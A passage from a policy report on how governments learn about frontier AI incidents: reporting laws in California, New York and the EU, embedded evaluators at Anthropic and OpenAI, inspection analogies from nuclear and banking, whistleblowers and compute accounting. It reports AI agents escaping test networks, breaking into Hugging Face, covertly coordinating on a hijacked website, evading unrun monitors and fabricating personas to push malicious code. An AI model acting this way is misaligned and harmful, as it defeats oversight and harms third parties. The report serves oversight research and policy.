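New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, after the legislature rewrote it to match California's law. The act uses the same four categories of critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face attack would raise the same doubts there. Arnold and Llerena report that the Illinois law, SB 315, also copies the definition.

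The deadline is much shorter, since a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition matters because a company could otherwise delay its report by delaying its conclusion. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate set these at $10 million and $30 million.

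DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act as needed, whereas Cal OES has no such general power. The department could use this power to demand fuller reports, but it probably could not remove the injury requirement that the legislature wrote into the definition. It can also share summaries of internal risk with other governments, which California's law does not clearly allow.

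The European Union's rules come closer to covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply, sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code counts cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is injured. It also asks for much more than a short statement, including a root-cause analysis and updates until the company has resolved the incident.

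The code may not have covered all of the July attack. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The European Commission also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, after the attack.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | How officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
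| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES | No power of inspection in the act; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services | The department can write rules; the attorney general can sue |
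| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks and stolen weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |

Deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI announced its models' role one day after learning of it, sooner than any of these rules would have required.

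Congress has not created a federal duty to report incidents, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If Congress passed a reporting rule at least as strict as California's, Cal OES could let developers follow the federal rule instead, and California might then receive no reports. New York's law addresses this by requiring developers to send the state a copy of whatever they send to the federal government.

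### When should the duty begin?

Officials learn little new from reports that are required only after people are injured, because hospitals, police and journalists already notice when 50 people are hurt. A report might identify the model responsible, which is useful, but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

Legislators had drafted a different trigger for reporting and then abandoned it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, and a critical failure of controls. New York's early draft used almost the same list. Wiener told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

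OpenAI's records offer a test of this kind of trigger. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were moving through the company's research network, and on 5 July they found an intruder with administrator control of a server. If either discovery counted as a critical failure of controls, New York's draft 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June or 8 July. Officials would then have had eleven or three days' warning before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, though they might have judged the early signs harmless, as OpenAI's on-call staff did.

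The drawback is the number of reports. A duty to report every sign of a model going online would have buried Anthropic's four serious incidents among 9.2 million transcripts. Both abandoned drafts tried to avoid this by requiring evidence of increased risk, but the company must then decide how worrying an incident is before it has to tell anyone, which is the problem Arnold and Llerena identified.

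A broad trigger may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell described this effect for product testing. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in the rules on internal use, which require companies to report their risk assessments but set no standard for them, and so give companies a reason to do fewer or worse ones.

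Grading incidents by severity would ease both problems. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions that separate an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. It also defined serious incidents and serious hazards. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident, and the message board that agents built in May was a hazard. SB 53 requires no report of either unless the deception category applies.

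Arnold and Llerena would scale reporting requirements to the severity of the event. Companies would report most events periodically, and could combine and anonymize these reports. For a severe event, a company could send a brief notice immediately and the details after it had dealt with the danger. They would ask for information that is unexpected, that points to advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveals a failure of safety or security.

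These criteria are sensible, but "unexpected" still leaves much to the company's judgement. Immediate notices would work better if they depended on events that a company can observe without deciding what a model intended, such as a model reaching a network it was supposed to be cut off from, a model obtaining credentials nobody gave it, or anyone copying weights without permission. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, and would not have needed to decide whether the agents were being deceptive to know that this had happened.

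Someone must also decide which reports to pass on. New York's law lists factors for its regulator to consider, including how severe the incident is, whether the risk continues and whether other agencies need to coordinate. California's law directs Cal OES to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before it shares a report. Those risks are real, but a cautious official who reads only California's list will find more reasons to withhold a report than to send it to people who could act on it.

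### What chemical companies had to report

For half a century, American chemicals law has imposed a reporting duty that applies even if no harm has occurred. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA now interprets "immediately" as within 30 days.

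Under the agency's guidance, a company should judge whether a risk is substantial by weighing how serious the effect is against how likely it is, ignoring the chemical's economic benefits. For the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, it needs very little evidence that people have been exposed. A possible catastrophe can therefore be reportable on weaker evidence than a minor harm.

The guidance also treats a company as having information as soon as any employee capable of appreciating its significance obtains it. Such a rule would have mattered at OpenAI, where the leaders handling the incident in July didn't know what other staff had seen in May and June. The rule gives companies a reason to set up ways for staff to report bad news to leaders, because the leaders' ignorance is no excuse.

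The chemical company DuPont broke the duty for two decades, according to the EPA. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, and found that at least one had passed it to her fetus. By the mid-1980s it had detected PFOA in local drinking water. The EPA learned of this evidence in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's internal documents while suing the company on behalf of a local farmer.

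The EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004. DuPont said it had met its reporting duties and that PFOA had no known harmful effects on people. In December 2005 it settled without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA described the penalty as the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law, but the whole settlement came to less than 0.1 per cent of DuPont's sales that year.

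DuPont's defence shows that even with a better trigger, a company can dispute whether a finding must be reported. DuPont had the blood results and could argue that they did not amount to a substantial risk, and for 20 years nobody else was in a position to disagree. A frontier developer could make the same argument about an ambiguous test result, with a much smaller penalty at stake. California's maximum penalty is about a tenth of what DuPont paid in penalties, although the state could count several violations separately.

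The EPA had more success with a partial amnesty. In 1991 it invited companies to search their files for results they should have reported, in return for fixed penalties capped at $1 million per company. Companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports. The response suggests that they had been holding a great deal of unreported evidence, and that firms will look for it when the penalty is limited and predictable. But the agency also had an enormous amount to read, and it still didn't receive DuPont's blood results.

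A similar offer might suit AI developers, because they keep logs of old tests and can search them quickly, as Anthropic did in July. A state could promise low, fixed penalties to any developer that searched its past evaluations by a certain date and reported what it found, and set much higher penalties for anything discovered afterwards.

### The company's own account

Officials who receive a report under any of these laws depend on the developer to have noticed the incident, classified it correctly and understood it. The August hearing gave an early indication of how this can go wrong even when companies cooperate.

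Anthropic's witness told legislators that the company had found three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems while believing they were still in a test. The company later revised both the count and the explanation. The California State Assembly's background paper for the same hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), repeated OpenAI's explanation that its agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research corrected this 16 days later. The legislators received two wrong explanations that morning, which could have happened without anyone trying to mislead them.

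A formal report would have contained the same mistakes, since the companies believed what they said. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exception is fair, and without it companies would have good reason to write as little as possible. But both California and New York let the developer decide whether to amend a report when it learns more. Requiring a correction would be an easy improvement, though it would help only when someone had rechecked the evidence and found the error.

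The California hearing also showed that a narrow duty adds little when companies already disclose incidents voluntarily. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. When she asked whether any reports had arrived through the official portal, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Companies can stop disclosing voluntarily at any time. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. That incident had not been public before, and SB 53 did not cover it either.

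## Can inspectors inside the companies close the gap?

An incident report can contain only what the developer noticed and understood. An inspector who works inside the company can read the logs and question the engineers, even about things nobody thought to report. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their overseers, makes the case for such inspectors in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitors that cover only some uses of a model.

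In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month. Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI has.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The six METR staff have company desks and equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says they can see nearly as much as its own risk-assessment team. It can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

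METR had less freedom when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The older terms let Anthropic block publication altogether, and the reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic did not block or redact anything, but readers had to trust that it hadn't.

METR's study of how much research has sped up at Anthropic is the best indication of how useful deeper access is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

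METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's capability threshold is a doubling, so an official who read only the public version would have thought the company was more confident of being below the threshold than it was.

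But METR couldn't pass on everything it learned. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A government that reads the report therefore gets a knowledgeable outsider's conclusion without most of the best evidence for it. Anthropic has refused to give that evidence to a committee of the British Parliament.

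The published terms are vaguer about warnings. Amodei listed reporting incidents among the evaluators' tasks but did not say who should receive the reports. METR can put a warning in a public report, but that is slow. California's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of a developer, so they probably would not protect an outside assessor who gave officials confidential evidence.

Anthropic can also end the arrangement, since no law requires it to keep METR inside the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too many ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

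Gyges is right about authority. METR's record on independence is better than its social ties might suggest, since it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a risk report and an early-warning threshold. However, neither disagreement forced Anthropic to stop doing anything. Nobody has yet seen how the arrangement works when an evaluator's finding would mean the company giving up its most valuable model.

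### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside assessors. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. The details below come mainly from the assessors' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
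| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

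Apollo Research has six people on the project for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce has six weeks. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work more than inspection.

OpenAI keeps more control over these assessors than Anthropic keeps over METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on every request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders need those results most because they have the fewest other ways to learn about these models.

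Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo's team that a model once switched off its own monitor. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may also request a delay before publication.

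Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee couldn't report something alarming in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

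By 4 December Apollo was warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

Under Transluce's published terms, disagreements go to an OpenAI contact, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings. Conscientious directors could order a halt. But the terms don't mention governments, so an alarming finding about an internal model could reach the board without any government official learning of it.

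The assessors' right to describe what the company has withheld is still useful. In Dye's model, a developer can safely stay silent because outsiders don't know whether it has evidence. Outsiders who read that the company removed evidence, or refused to confirm a conversation, learn that it has some. Officials can then ask for something specific, as the British committee did, although they need legal power to force the company to provide it.

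### Putting government evaluators in the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would supply some of that power by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer, it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

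The main change would be whom the evaluators answer to. Anthropic can withdraw access from METR's staff, but a company that shut out a government evaluator would be breaking the law. Government evaluators could also report to a body able to act on their findings. Much would depend on the final wording, particularly whether it let evaluators enter any office, question any employee in private and warn other agencies immediately.

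The draft's timing is a serious weakness, because most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

### What power adds: nuclear plants and banks

America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They work at the plant every day, in an office the owner must provide. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The owner doesn't choose the inspectors or edit their reports. It also needs the NRC's licence to run the reactor, so it can't end the arrangement and keep operating it.

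Bank examiners have similar advantages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. By law they may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their findings are confidential, but the regulator controls them. A bank can't withhold a document from examiners to keep it from competitors, because the examiners won't publish it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is different because METR informs the government mostly through what it publishes, so redactions that keep secrets from competitors also keep them from officials.

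Legal power hasn't guaranteed that inspectors notice serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked at the plant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have found the damage but lacked accurate information about the plant's condition. The NRC's own inspector general found that the commission had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection largely to spare its owner the cost.

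Examiners can also miss information that a bank leaves out of its reports. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in one unit lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about the unit out of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC, whose examiners had the power to demand the data, had failed to notice it was missing.

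Inspectors may also grow too close to the people they inspect, which economists call regulatory capture. They share a building with the company's staff, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, led a confidential review of supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners had become too deferential to banks. To prevent this, the NRC has limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, and the OCC replaces the lead examiner at a large bank every five years. Senior bank examiners must also, by law, wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised.

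AI companies have begun to borrow these rules. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But rotation works best when many people are qualified, and in AI it could remove the few evaluators who understand a particular company's systems.

Payment is another possible source of capture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Banks and nuclear plants also fund most of their own supervision, but they pay fees to a regulator, which hires and assigns the inspectors. Company money does less harm when the company can't choose the evaluator or cut off the funds. Congress could apply the same system to AI without spending much public money.

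An inspector may find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they had identified. In terms of the five steps from evidence to action, the supervisors had the evidence and understood much of it, but did not turn it into an urgent finding.

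### The completeness problem

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that accurate declarations can still be badly incomplete. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq declared its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material broadly in order.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to buildings that inspectors had been visiting. They had missed it because routine inspections covered only the places where Iraq said it kept nuclear material.

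The IAEA's response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries adopt voluntarily. It widened inspections in three main ways:

- **Broader declarations.** A country must describe activities that could support a weapons programme even if they involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site.
- **Access beyond declared material.** Inspectors can visit other places to check for undeclared activity, generally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.
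- **Physical evidence.** They can take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium.

The IAEA words its conclusions according to how much it has been able to check. If a country has only the older type of agreement, the agency can conclude that declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force and a wider evaluation has raised no concerns, it can conclude the same about all of the country's nuclear material. An inspector at an AI company could likewise distinguish a finding that the models examined met the company's safety policy from the much stronger finding that the company has no other model that breaches it.

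Current assessments support only the weaker statement. METR's work at OpenAI covers one selected training run. In an earlier exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But an outsider without a complete list of a company's models has to take the company's word for which is most capable. METR and Redwood faced a small version of this problem after the Hugging Face attack, when a fuller set of transcripts led them to revise conclusions they had drawn from OpenAI's selection.

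A complete inventory would have to cover more than named models. Engineers save many versions of a model during training, produce "helpful-only" variants and retrain models for particular jobs. Unlike uranium, a copied model has no mass that would show up as missing, and the original remains where it was. Training one from scratch does use a great deal of computing power, however, so inspectors could borrow an idea from nuclear accounting and compare a company's total supply with its declared uses:

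unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours available − (declared training + declared experiments + service to customers + idle time)

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 such chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so a run of that size would use almost a third of its supply and be hard to hide. A company with a million chips could complete the run with about 3 per cent of its supply over the same period. Inspectors there would need records of chip use accurate to within a few per cent, and would also have to check that work labelled as customer service wasn't something else.

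This accounting can't find everything. Retraining an existing model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less computing power than training a new one, so inspectors wouldn't notice it among ordinary experiments. Connecting a model to new tools takes almost no computing power. A company could also rent chips under another firm's name, which a check of its own data centres would miss.

Inspectors would therefore need several kinds of evidence. They could pick computing jobs at random and ask to see what each one produced, look for stored models that are missing from the inventory, and interview staff without a manager present. Von Arx argues for interviews, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". To go undetected, a false declaration would then have to match the computing records, the stored files and what many people remember.

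Inspectors may find a contradiction without being able to resolve it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. An AI developer could not withdraw from American law so easily, but if inspectors are there at its invitation, it can end the invitation when they ask an awkward question.

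### Secrets, security and a shortage of inspectors

Developers' main objection to wider inspection is that it would expose trade secrets. Details of how a company trains its models may be worth billions of dollars to a rival. This is a better argument for strict confidentiality than for refusing access. The Additional Protocol lets countries protect commercially sensitive information during a visit, for instance by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Byrne, the British committee's chair, likewise asked to receive METR's full report in confidence. Developers may still worry that an administration that favours some companies would misuse their secrets, and the events of June give some grounds for that worry. Criminal penalties for disclosure and a record of who read each document would reduce the risk.

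Inspectors could also give thieves and spies another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and that in May somebody systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information but treated both incidents as near-misses. Governments can be breached too, as the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management showed in 2015. Inspectors can reduce the danger by working in the developer's offices on its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, so that neither weights nor logs leave the building. But the company can then see what they are reading, which could help it anticipate their findings.

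The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR studied a leading AI company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, while the OCC had about 65 examiners at a single bank. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Money can pay for training, but most people who already understand frontier models work for developers, often at salaries a government can't match.

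Even a large inspectorate would lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra wants more of the evidence made public because safety standards can't develop from private judgements that nobody else can examine.

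Her objection is strong against certificates of safety but weaker against inspections that only establish facts. An inspector doesn't need a theory of misalignment to find out whether monitors were running during a hacking test, whether agents reached the internet or whether a model is missing from the inventory. These inspections would also produce records that researchers could use to develop better measures.

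### What inspection would change

If an inspector had legal access and could report directly to a regulator, the government would no longer depend on a developer's willingness to speak. The developer could no longer withhold a test result, describe it more confidently in public than in private, or decide alone that an incident wasn't worth reporting. The voluntary arrangements remove only part of this dependence, because the developer still controls how long they last and much of what reaches officials.

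Officials would still depend on the developer to create records and to provide a complete list of what there is to inspect. OpenAI's week of ignorance in July shows both how inspectors could help and what they could miss. A resident inspector could have read on 27 June that agents were moving through the company's research network, and a regulator might have halted the tests before the attack. But OpenAI had not run its monitors on those tests, so an inspector who relied on alerts during the attack would have seen nothing wrong and would have had to ask which tests were unmonitored.

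## Can a state find out without the developer's help?

An inspector who asks which tests went unmonitored still gets the answer from the developer's own staff and files. To check it, officials need evidence that doesn't come through the developer. Such evidence can come from employees, chip and electricity records, public models, victims, competitors and spies. Governments can also compel a developer to answer, but the developer is still the source of the information.

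### Employees who speak up

Employees come closest to knowing what their company knows. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cited *The New York Times*. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August, it didn't mention the warnings.

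California's SB 53 protects some people who raise such concerns, most strongly "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, they may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger. If a covered employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

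The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes large gaps in the act's protections. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for safety. The act doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even when danger is imminent, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. A report may also lead to no action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

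An OpenAI engineer who saw agents reach the internet in May would probably have struggled to qualify under SB 53, because nobody could have tied the early signs to harm on the scale that the law counts as catastrophic.

Federal law adds little protection for employees who report a danger. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would help an employee who thought a developer had misled its investors, but it doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill went to a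 committee, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no later action.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, which shows how exposed such people are. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. It said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, and they deny sharing anything confidential outside their duties. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as proof that self-policing fails. However, he and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if the researchers were whistleblowers, SB 53 would probably not have protected their conversations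 with Redwood, because Redwood is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

### A ceiling from electricity and a floor from public models

Companies can hide a test result more easily than a data centre. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips and that relatively few large sites hold most of the world's AI computing power. Officials can study satellite images, power connections and purchase records without asking the developer. Many developers also rent computing power from cloud companies, which keep their own records of how much each customer uses. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

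From a site's electricity use, officials can calculate the largest training run it could have supported. Suppose that each chip needs 1,400 watts, including cooling, and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

largest possible run = (power in watts ÷ 1,400) × 4 × 10^14 × seconds of operation

A site drawing 140 megawatts has about 100,000 such chips and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. But it would draw roughly the same power answering customers' questions, so its power use gives only an upper limit on how much training it did.

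The ceiling also becomes a weaker guide to ability every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year later, the same site could match the result of that 29-day run in about ten days on the low estimate, or half a day on the high one. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records. A model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a handful, so officials would learn almost nothing about a stolen copy from electricity records.

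Officials can use public models to estimate the least that leading developers are able to build. If anybody can download a model that writes working exploits, the leading developers can very probably build one at least as good. Officials need no permission to test an open-weight model, and they can retrain it to stop refusing requests, which brings them closer to what a company's own staff see. Such tests can also show that an alarm is exaggerated, as Anthropic tried to do in June by comparing Fable with weaker models.

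The floor is always somewhat out of date because companies use or test models such as Mythos Preview and Astra for weeks before outsiders can. If a company never releases a model, the delay has no limit. A wide gap between floor and ceiling gives officials reason to ask what the company did with the rest of its chips, though it may simply have used them to serve customers.

### Victims, volunteers, rivals and spies

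Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did, and outsiders have since found more. On the hijacked German website, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), the agents used the site to communicate for weeks and may have impersonated its administrators. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June and had taken steps to cut off access. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found other affected sites.

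This evidence is valuable because the developer can't withdraw it. OpenAI had described its agents' behaviour in July at length, yet outsiders could show from public web pages that the problem was wider. But outsiders find only what is visible outside the company, and they may not understand what they see. In one of AISI's tests, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online profiles and used them to press an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). The maintainer would have seen several insistent strangers and had no obvious reason to suspect a single AI agent.

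A state can learn about a developer's AI from rival companies, which understand the technology well. They can test each other's public products, as Amazon reportedly did with Fable, and they hire each other's staff. A discovery at one company is also evidence about the others, because developers use similar methods and chips. However, a rival profits when officials restrict a competitor, and it can't examine the competitor's internal models, so officials should give most weight to a rival's warning when they can repeat the test behind it.

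A government's spies might learn what a developer knows, but the American government can't easily spy on American developers. The NSA may not target a US company under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, its main authority for collecting foreigners' communications from American providers. Other national security surveillance inside the country generally requires a court to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Foreign intelligence services don't observe these limits, so a hostile state could conceivably learn of an alarming test result at an American company before the American government did. Intelligence is more useful to the United States for watching developers in China, but a stolen test score is hard to interpret without the people who ran the test, and acting on it may reveal how the spies got it.

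Police have stronger powers inside the country. They can get a warrant to search a company's records if they have probable cause to suspect a crime, and Blumenthal's letter suggests that the Hugging Face break-in could count as one. But a dangerous test result is not a crime, so police are likely to get a warrant only after an attack.

### What Brussels can demand

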